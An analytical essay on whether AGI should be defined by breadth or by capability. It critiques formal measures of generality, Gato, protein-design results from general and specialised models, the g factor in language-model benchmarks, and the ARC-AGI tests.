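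The conclusion is right, since someone can want a versatile robot without believing in athletic intelligence. But the thought experiment does little to support it, because the setup determines the outcomes. The stability engineer fails at polo only because that engineer's list left out polo, while the generality engineer's list happened to include it. If the three sports make incompatible demands, the generality engineer's robot has to compromise between them too. The definition of realism is also easy to meet with a finite list of the robot's scores at the three sports, because each sport's rule can simply return the score for that sport. Realism in this form is therefore trivially true. The interesting version is that one or two numbers can predict performance on a great many tasks, and the thought experiment can't show whether that is true.

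Defining generality as an average is also a problem. Suppose an all-round robot scores 0.5 at each of three sports, and a handball specialist scores 0.9 at handball and 0.3 at the other two. Both average 0.5, so by this definition they are equally general. Dhar and colleagues recognise this problem and later switch to a measure based on how a model's success is spread over easy and hard tasks.

Their empirical evidence is a set of graphs. One compares models' results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, which consist of abstract visual puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The rankings differ, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that a model with a higher ARC score does not necessarily do better on LMArena. Other graphs show that success on ARC does not reliably carry over to question answering, extracting information from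 text, or programming problems.

This is weak evidence for their proposal. They report no correlation coefficient, and "not necessarily" would be true if just one pair of models were in the opposite order, even if the two rankings otherwise agreed closely. Voters in LMArena may also reward a pleasant style, so a mismatch could come from a flaw in either test. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't test generality. To show that generality is the better measure, Dhar and colleagues would have to score each model for generality and find that the scores predict people's preferences, or practical usefulness, better than ARC does.

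They also argue mathematically that testing a model on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its overall performance by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks would make the estimate ten times as precise. The proof has a gap. It derives two separate errors, one that shrinks with more examples per task and one that shrinks with more tasks, then replaces both with a single, smaller error without justification. A broader test is still a better guide to how a model will do on new tasks of the same kind. That gives testers a reason to use many tasks, but it doesn't show that developers should build general systems.

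Dhar and colleagues disagree that a good specialised system is all anyone needs. They argue that narrow systems are often brittle and hard to maintain across different settings, and that a system must be general to be robust where tasks keep changing. This is a good argument for customer service or office work, but it is less convincing for the systems that started the debate, because the rules of chess and the chemistry of proteins do not change.

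### Gato was broad but weak

DeepMind's Gato system shows that breadth can achieve little without much capability. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how a single neural network learned 604 tasks, including chatting, captioning images, playing Atari video games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Its developers converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into the same kind of numerical sequence, and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it.

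Gato scored more than halfway between a random player and a system trained specifically for the task on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It equalled or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. But the specialised systems that had produced its Atari training data outperformed it, and a version of Gato trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44 games. This suggests that training on many kinds of task made Gato worse at individual ones. Gato was a small model even for its time, with about 1.2 billion adjustable parameters, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot.

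Gato attracted attention as a possible step towards AGI but changed little outside research. It was broader than AlphaFold but had less impact, which suggests that breadth is not what matters most. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asked how many tasks a machine would need to perform to count as a general intelligence, whether thousands or millions, and if anyone could list them.

The reply is that Gato's breadth was limited. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that Gato needed further training for tasks it had not seen, because it could not take in enough examples at once to learn from them on the spot. It had many skills, but it lacked the usefulness for unforeseen tasks that the practical argument relies on.

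Later work also suggests that breadth helps once the underlying model is capable enough. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that began as a language model able to process images and then learned to handle objects, navigate, play video games and operate software. It outperformed or came close to specialised systems on many benchmarks. In one simulated task, picking up objects in places it had not seen before, it succeeded 83% of the time and beat a specialised system that had direct access to the state of the simulation. Gato therefore supports the two-condition criterion better than it supports either condition alone.

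### Narrow systems with large effects

Narrow systems can also be very important. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, has released ESMFold2, a specialised program that predicts protein structures, and a free atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days instead of months or years. A biologist with this problem would not benefit from a system that could also do unrelated tasks.

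A participant in the online discussion *AGI considered harmful* argues by analogy with the Industrial Revolution that someone in the nineteenth century might have envisioned an "artificial general machine", but "machining" turned out not to be one thing. The comparison is useful, but the computer is a counterexample. It is a general machine for processing information, and it replaced many specialised devices, from adding machines to typewriters.

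AI research is the most consequential example of a skill that might matter even in a system with few others. Todd thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that fully general AI might follow soon afterwards. In early 2026 he put the chance of AI research being automated before 2029 at about 25%. A system that excelled at AI research could then transform the world while still unable to do most people's jobs.

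A system that could do AI research might not be very narrow. It would have to write code, do mathematics, choose promising questions, plan experiments and explain the results, which would make it far broader than AlphaFold. Part of its importance would come from the general systems it helped to build. Still, the example shows that a system can have enormous effects without being general enough to count as AGI. People who care mainly about effects therefore have good reason to watch for particular skills as well as breadth.

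### Are general models taking over specialist work?

If general models come to do what specialised ones do, the choice between breadth and depth will matter less. Reed and colleagues expected in 2022 that they would, arguing that general methods which make better use of computing power have tended to eventually overtake specialised ones. Protein design is a good test because specialised AI has been so successful there.

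In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new protein shapes, and the sequences of chemical building blocks that produce them, using only reasoning and code. Users could switch tasks by changing the written instructions, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training to accept a new kind of information.

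The main laboratory experiment concerned minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The division of labour was as follows:

1. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, with the place of attachment marked, and wrote code that generated shapes for the minibinders.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, proposed sequences to produce those shapes.
3. Other specialised models helped the researchers choose which candidates to make.
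4. OpenAI's research partner Onava made and tested 322 candidates.

Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) attached to their targets. Of those 35, 18 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes, reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as attachment.

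In other experiments, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself. It redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 redesigned versions (70%) still bound their target. It also wrote new sequences for minibinders with given shapes, and for three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 proteins (13%) bound their target.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. The table combines figures from Infobae and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a Chinese news report. The "internal model" is an unreleased OpenAI research model.

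| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given structural feature | Internal model: 43.7% success | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | Internal model: 18.9% success | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Work out how a small molecule attaches to a protein | GPT-6.2: about 93% accuracy | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predict a protein's complete structure from its sequence | Internal model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

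The scores in the last row measure how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. AlphaFold became famous for this task, and the general models are still far behind on it, but they are improving. According to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, GPT-5.6 scored 0.16 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 before the internal model reached 0.38.

Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used, so outsiders can't easily check. The unpublished shapes are evidence against simple copying. HeadTopics also reports that 38 of the 123 successful minibinder sequences matched the originals at only 30–50% of positions, which is further evidence against it.

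OpenAI's recent models provide evidence both for and against the need to specialise. In 2025, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* described GPT-4b micro, a model specially trained on protein data. By late 2026, the company's general models could do a good deal of protein design without that special training. In between, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biology. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that it beat the general models GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tests. That suggests specialising still helped, although a newer model might have beaten older ones anyway.

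Researchers close to the work do not expect specialised models to disappear soon. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, thinks they are still needed for key stages. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI* reports that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects them to keep an advantage on most individual tasks.

A general model can also use specialised ones as tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026) notes in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* that specialised programs already design protein binders well, but that running them takes expertise and days of work. To find out how much of that expertise and labour Anthropic's model Claude could supply, Shanehsazzadeh put the working knowledge for a whole design project into one set of instructions. Claude does not have to match ESMFold2 at predicting protein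 structures, because it can run that program.

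## Can generality be measured separately from ability?

Anyone who thinks breadth matters more than depth needs a way to measure breadth by itself. The grading schemes for AGI do not provide one, because raising the performance standard can make the same system look narrower.

### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious formal measure of intelligence combines breadth and ability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. (This is the same Shane Legg who suggested the name AGI.) According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is:

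Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins the coins if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
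- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. This is the part of the formula that represents ability.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
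- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what you have seen.

Deep Blue gets a very low score. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is a complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude learning program does better. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time, and otherwise tries something at random. It can take advantage of simple patterns in a great many environments, though it is not good at anything difficult.

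So the formula ranks general systems above narrow ones in cases like this, but nobody can tell from the final score how much of it comes from breadth. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 1/2. A generalist that earns 4/7 of the reward in all three scores 4/7 × 7/8, which is also 1/2.

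A further practical problem is that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They don't know how well a human would score, but suspect the score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

### Two numbers instead of one

Legg and Hutter also noticed that a complex environment can be easy. If an environment with elaborate rules gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that does nothing will succeed. They had reasons to weight environments by complexity anyway. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues start from difficulty instead, which lets them score each agent's capability and generality separately.

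How even an agent's scores are across tasks is not a reliable measure of generality, because it ignores how hard the questions are. In one example, two agents each answer 24 questions, grouped into six tasks, and each gets 15 right. The first agent gets something right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But the second agent does well on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones, whereas the first gets every question from one subject area wrong, even the easy ones.

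Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general if it can do all the tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They calculate its scores as follows:

1. Give every task a difficulty, *h*. This can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how other agents do on it.
2. At each difficulty, find the agent's average success, ψ(*h*), which runs from 0 to 1.
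3. Add up success over all difficulties to get capability: Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*. On a graph of success against difficulty, this is the area under the curve.
4. Add up success again, but count each success in proportion to its difficulty. This is the first moment: M = ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h*.
5. Calculate the spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
6. Generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread means a more general agent.

Step 5 works because, for a given capability, M is smallest when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it. M is then Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero. If the agent fails some easy tasks and solves harder ones in their place, both M and the spread rise.

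Here are the results for four imaginary agents, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Capability, Ψ | First moment, M | Spread, S | Generality, 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder: solves every task up to 5 and none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half-solver: solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Upside-down expert: solves only the tasks above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
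| Beginner: solves every task up to 2 and none above | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

For example, the half-solver has Ψ = 0.5 × 10 = 5 and M = 0.5 × 50 = 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5.

The all-rounder, the half-solver and the upside-down expert have the same capability but differ in generality. The beginner is as general as the all-rounder but much weaker. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that a real system could be like the beginner, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of things, but only simple ones. In 2021 they described large language models in roughly these terms.

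A system that solves half the tasks at each difficulty level might be perfect with text and useless with pictures, if each level has equal numbers of both. The spread of its successes across levels reveals a problem even if nobody has sorted the tasks into text and pictures. High generality also makes an agent predictable. A perfectly general agent that solves one task will solve every easier one.

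### Where the measure misleads

The formula gives an odd result for chess engines. Suppose 1% of the tasks at every level are chess problems, and an engine solves all of these and nothing else. Its capability is only 0.1, because Ψ averages over all the tasks, not just those in the system's speciality. Its spread is about 1, so its generality is also about 1, which is five times the half-solver's. A system that solved 99% of the tasks at every level would have the same generality as the engine.

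This happens because an agent with very few successes can only have a small spread. An agent that fails everything has a spread of zero and so counts as perfectly general, which is the same problem as with the chicken and the Rubik's cube.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality, which corrects for this by comparing an agent's spread with the spreads possible at its capability. It runs from −1 to +1. The all-rounder and the beginner score +1, the upside-down expert scores −1, and any agent that does equally well at every difficulty scores 0. This is an improvement, but the half-solver and the chess engine both score 0, although the half-solver can do fifty times as many tasks.

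The measure does separate two properties, but the one it calls generality is closer to consistency, meaning whether an agent does the easy things before the hard ones, than to breadth. Identifying a narrow system also requires looking at its capability, or else checking what share of the easiest tasks it can do. The chess engine can do 1% of them, the half-solver 50%, and the all-rounder and the beginner 100%.

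### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new test results. The table gives the normalised generality for some of these tests, averaged over everyone who took each one, and the correlation between generality and capability. A correlation of 0 means the two were unrelated, and 1 means they rose together perfectly.

| Test | Subjects | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
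|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing or completing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising objects in distorted pictures | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Atari games, with difficulty set by a human's scores | 23 AI systems and a human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

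In the maze test, people had to find the route that collected the most dots. Knowing how capable someone was gave almost no information about how general they were. About 13% of participants had negative generality, meaning they did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones. They may have used a strategy that suited only some mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

The letter series give the clearest example of a machine scoring differently on ability and generality. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with the kind of pattern they looked for, but failed easy ones with a different kind.

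Object recognition is the exception, since the more capable groups were also much more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that this correlation may have arisen because the test covered only a small range of difficulties. People and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the easiest pictures, but none of the six neural networks were.

In most of the tests, more capable agents did not tend to be less general. They would have if this measure fit an old idea of the psychologist Charles Spearman, who thought that general intelligence is more evident in less able groups.

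The evidence is good enough to show that capability and generality can vary independently. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of breadth that matters for AGI, because most of these tests consisted of one kind of problem, and someone can be perfectly general at mazes but unable to read. The AI systems are also from 2021 or earlier, so the paper's finding that humans tended to be more general than machines may no longer hold. Even then, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general on one set of simple learning problems.

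### The formula in "On the Measure of a Model"

Dhar and colleagues, who want researchers to evaluate models by generality and not by intelligence, say that they take their measure from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But the formula they print is a different one:

S² = ∫(*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*, where *h̄* = M/Ψ

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. The results change considerably because this formula measures how far the agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, while the original measures how far they are from being the easiest tasks.

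| Agent | Spread, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Spread, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder (solves everything up to 5) | 0 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Half-solver | 5 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Upside-down expert (solves only tasks above 5) | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Beginner (solves everything up to 2) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.22 |

The all-rounder and the upside-down expert now get the same score. This is especially unfortunate because the formula fails to distinguish the kind of systems Dhar and colleagues use to justify it. They argue that an average score is not enough because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones.

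The beginner also scores about four times as high for generality as the all-rounder, even though the all-rounder can do everything the beginner can. An agent that learns harder tasks without forgetting any easier ones always becomes less general by this formula. The formula also gives extreme specialists very high scores. An agent that solves only tasks with difficulties between 4.9 and 5.1 scores about 39, far above anything in the table.

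This looks like a slip, because the text describes a small spread as success concentrated on the easier tasks, which is what the original formula measures. As of January 2026, the only version of the Dhar and colleagues paper, dated 14 November 2025, contains this formula. Their verbal argument for looking at success at each difficulty still holds with the original formula, but the printed one is unsuitable for scoring a model.

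### The g factor describes a population

Psychologists have a much older way of studying general intelligence. In 1904, Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single underlying factor, *g*, explains this.

To estimate *g*, researchers give many people a set of tests and find the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this combination typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. The estimate is quite robust, since *g* scores from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

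Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think it is only a statistical summary. For instance, the tests may correlate because each draws on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests.

On either view, the strength of *g* depends on how the members of a group differ, so researchers can't calculate it for one person or one AI system. If a group of models ranged from terrible at every test to merely bad at every test, *g* would be very strong, though none of the models would be good at anything. If the group were instead a thousand copies of one superb generalist, they would all get the same scores, and researchers would find no *g* because there would be no differences to explain.

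An individual's *g* score is a kind of weighted average. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, an earlier set of notes on measuring generality, points out that the score does not show whether someone succeeds at most tasks but fails systematically at one particular kind. Conversely, some of the 496 people in the maze results were individually very general, even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation among them.

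The dependence on a group is a worse problem for AI because programs are easy to copy. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that adding several copies of one strange specialist to the population could make the ordinary systems the unusual ones.

### The rise and fall of G

Researchers have nevertheless looked for a general factor in language models, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, and they usually find a strong one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in one earlier study and 0.73 in another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

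Krakauer asked whether this factor, which the paper calls G, has changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive and averaged 0.82.

The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. G accounted for 90% of the variation among these models. Some of this reflects progress over time, since newer models generally do better than older ones on every benchmark. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure was 77%.

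Comparing models released close together gives a similar picture:

- March 2023 to March 2024: G accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models.
- April to September 2024: it accounted for 77%, again among seven models.
- After September 2024: it accounted for 64%, but this is from four models on only four benchmarks, which is too few for a statistical test.

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained larger models on more data, and then began to specialise. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and others tuned their models for programming or for using tools. This is plausible, but seven models is a small sample. The correlations may also have weakened because, as models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together and the remaining differences become mostly noise.

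Krakauer also argues that models have hidden specialities, so that a gain in one area comes with a loss in another, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once G is removed. The negative average is weak evidence for this. G is close to a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must sum to nearly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and the paper reports −0.24. The individual correlations are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

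Between the first two periods, the average benchmark score rose from 59% to 80%. The models improved overall while their profiles became less alike. The fall of G therefore does not mean that models became less general, as it would if G measured the generality of AI systems.

### Every measure needs a yardstick

All these measures depend on choices made beforehand. For universal intelligence, the choice is the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that switching to another machine changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But each bit doubles or halves the environment's weight in the score, so a difference of 20 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a proof that for any environment, some reference machine makes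 an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. For example, Deep Blue would get a very high score on a reference machine that had chess built in as its shortest program.

Measures of capability and generality both depend on the choice of tasks and difficulty scale. If the tasks are all chess problems, a chess engine can be perfectly general. The scale matters even when everyone agrees about which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo notes, for example, that switching to a logarithmic scale changes an agent's measured capability.

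The effect of changing the scale can be large. Suppose testers instead replace every difficulty *h* with *h*²/10. The scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks stay in the same order, but the old midpoint of 5 becomes 2.5. All three agents had a capability of 5 on the old scale. On the new one, the all-rounder's capability drops to 2.5, the half-solver's stays at 5, and the upside-down expert's rises to 7.5. The all-rounder remains perfectly general because it still solves all the easiest tasks first.

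Measures of generality are less reliable when people disagree about which tasks are harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements, using two ratings of how hard each flower was to classify. The first rating was the number of most similar flowers that belonged to another species. With this rating, more capable programs tended to be less general, and the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. The second rating was the number of yes-or-no questions a simple decision procedure needed to classify the flower. With this rating, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.11.

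A low generality score may therefore result from a poor measure of difficulty rather than from the agent's behaviour. The rats in the smell test had low generality when difficulty was measured by the number of smells to remember. They may have been erratic, or the number of smells may be a poor guide to what rats find hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and hope that someone will eventually find a universal measure of difficulty.

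The disagreement is particularly sharp for AI because different tasks are hard for machines and for people. A computer from the 1980s, for example, can do long division but can't recognise a chair. If testers rate difficulty by how many people fail a task, division is harder, and the computer counts as lacking generality, since it can do the harder task but not the easier one. If they rate difficulty by how much computation a task takes, recognising a chair is harder, and the same computer counts as perfectly general but low in ability.

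## Does generality mean having many skills or being able to learn new ones?

When people call a system "able across a wide range of tasks", they could mean that it already has many skills or that it can learn them when it needs them. A firm relies on the second kind of ability when it hires an accountant and expects them to learn its software, clients and filing system after they start.

Testers try two hypothetical systems on 1,000 office tasks. The fixed system has a great many skills from its training but gains nothing from practice. The learner starts with few skills and improves with practice. The table shows how many tasks each can do.

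| Practice allowed | Fixed system | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 200 |
| One week | 900 | 600 |
| One year | 900 | 980 |

The fixed system looks far more general than the learner on the first day, but less general after a year. If the firm then replaces its software and half the tasks change completely, the fixed system drops to about 450 tasks and stays there, while the learner can recover. A claim about how general a system is should therefore specify how much practice the system gets.

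The writer Kaj Sotala has applied this distinction to language models. They are general in the sense that developers can train them to do an immensely wide range of tasks, but this differs from being able to learn widely while running. Sotala gave the example of models that programmed expertly and performed at PhD level on science exams, yet kept losing at tic-tac-toe without working out what to do about it. The distinction still holds, though the example is dated.

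The distinction between having skills and being able to learn them matters less if developers can add any skill that people want, because a customer may not care whether a model learned to fill in a tax form during training or on the job. But developers can only train for tasks they know about, and they have little reason to train for a procedure that only one small firm uses.

Language models are an intermediate case. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, but the model can still learn within a conversation because the conversation so far affects what it does next. What it learns is lost afterwards unless the software running the model saves it.

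### Definitions based on learning

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or learn to do them. It also sorts them by whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that "outperform humans", is about doing tasks rather than learning them.

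The best-known definition about learning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Goldfeder and colleagues quote Chollet's description of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Efficiency here depends on three quantities:

- Priors are whatever useful knowledge the system has before it meets the task.
- Experience is the relevant information it receives while practising.
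- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered.

If we leave out some weights, the formula for a task on which the system reaches a given level of skill is:

learning efficiency = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks in the chosen scope. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, both with a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 4.8. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1, so the first is ten times as intelligent at this game even though they play equally well.

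This is why a chess engine can play superbly and still score low on intelligence. If programmers have supplied everything the engine needs, it has nothing left to generalize to, so the top of the fraction is zero. Developers can also produce skill through huge amounts of practice, which makes the bottom of the fraction large. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate universal intelligence.

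Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, goes further and treats learning as a requirement for any intelligence. On this view, a calculator has no intelligence, but a microbe might have some. Xu defines an AGI as a computer system that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain other principles. In an open environment, nobody has set the boundaries of the problems in advance, and past patterns may stop holding. Because its resources are limited, the system cannot store everything and has to choose sensibly what to forget. Xu deliberately leaves the other principles unspecified, since researchers disagree about whether they should include reasoning, emotion or anything else.

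The argument for putting learning first is that a system able to adapt to an open environment can learn to do a wide range of tasks. Doing a wide range of tasks doesn't require the ability to learn, because programmers may have written instructions for each one.

That seems right, but Xu also concludes that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent only during training, which is doubtful for language models. By Xu's own definition, a system adapts if its performance tends to improve and its internal state changes in certain directions. A language model that plays a game better as the record of its moves grows meets both conditions, even though its parameters stay the same. A bigger problem is that the definition sets no minimum for how much or how quickly a system must learn, so although it describes what kind of thing an AGI is, we can't use it to judge whether a system is general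 enough.

Majumdar instead requires both kinds of generality. Breadth means that the system reaches some threshold on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Adaptivity requires the same after a limited number of practice rounds on the task. A separate condition, transfer, requires that practice on earlier tasks improve results on new ones, which excludes a system that has only a collection of unrelated skills.

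The adaptivity condition is too weak to require learning, because a fixed system that starts above the threshold meets it. The transfer condition does require improvement, but it is too strict, because an agent that did everything perfectly from the start would have no room to improve and so would not count as an AGI.

### Testing the ability to learn

Chollet also devised the ARC-AGI tests, which try to measure learning by limiting the role of priors and experience. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has a different rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes what these versions measured as "passive fluid intelligence". The solver is passive in that it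 receives all the information at once.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was very hard for the models of its time. In April 2025, o3, then one of the leading models, scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The average person scored 60%, and each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

That gap has closed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's competition. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen worked with the Fields Model Initiative. In the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the initiative's founder, Simon Frieder, restates Chollet's view that what matters is how efficiently an AI acquires the skills for new tasks, not how many tasks it can do after training.

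Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Gato. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but this small model did far better than o3, which could write programs and discuss almost any subject. Gato had hundreds of skills but could hardly learn a new one on the spot. The small model is close to the opposite, with few skills but an ability to learn new ones, at least within grid puzzles.

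### ARC-AGI-3

The third version is the set of games without instructions, so the solver has to find the information for itself. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that human game designers made each environment by hand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test:

1. Exploration: the player has to act to find out how the game works.
2. Modeling: it has to turn what it sees into a general picture that predicts what will happen next.
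3. Goal-setting: it has to work out what winning looks like, with few rewards to go by.
4. Planning and execution: it has to find a route to the goal and change course when something unexpected happens.

The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. The number of actions serves as a measure of what Chollet calls "experience". A program that tried every possible move might eventually complete a game, but it would score badly because it needed so much practice.

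The human baseline comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people and 135 environments. ARC Prize did not select people for their skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. It excludes players who did not complete the level, so it is a somewhat tougher standard than a typical person's performance.

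Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both from spring 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

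GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter". With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also keeps its reasoning. The gap is even more striking when we compare ARC Prize's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
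| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
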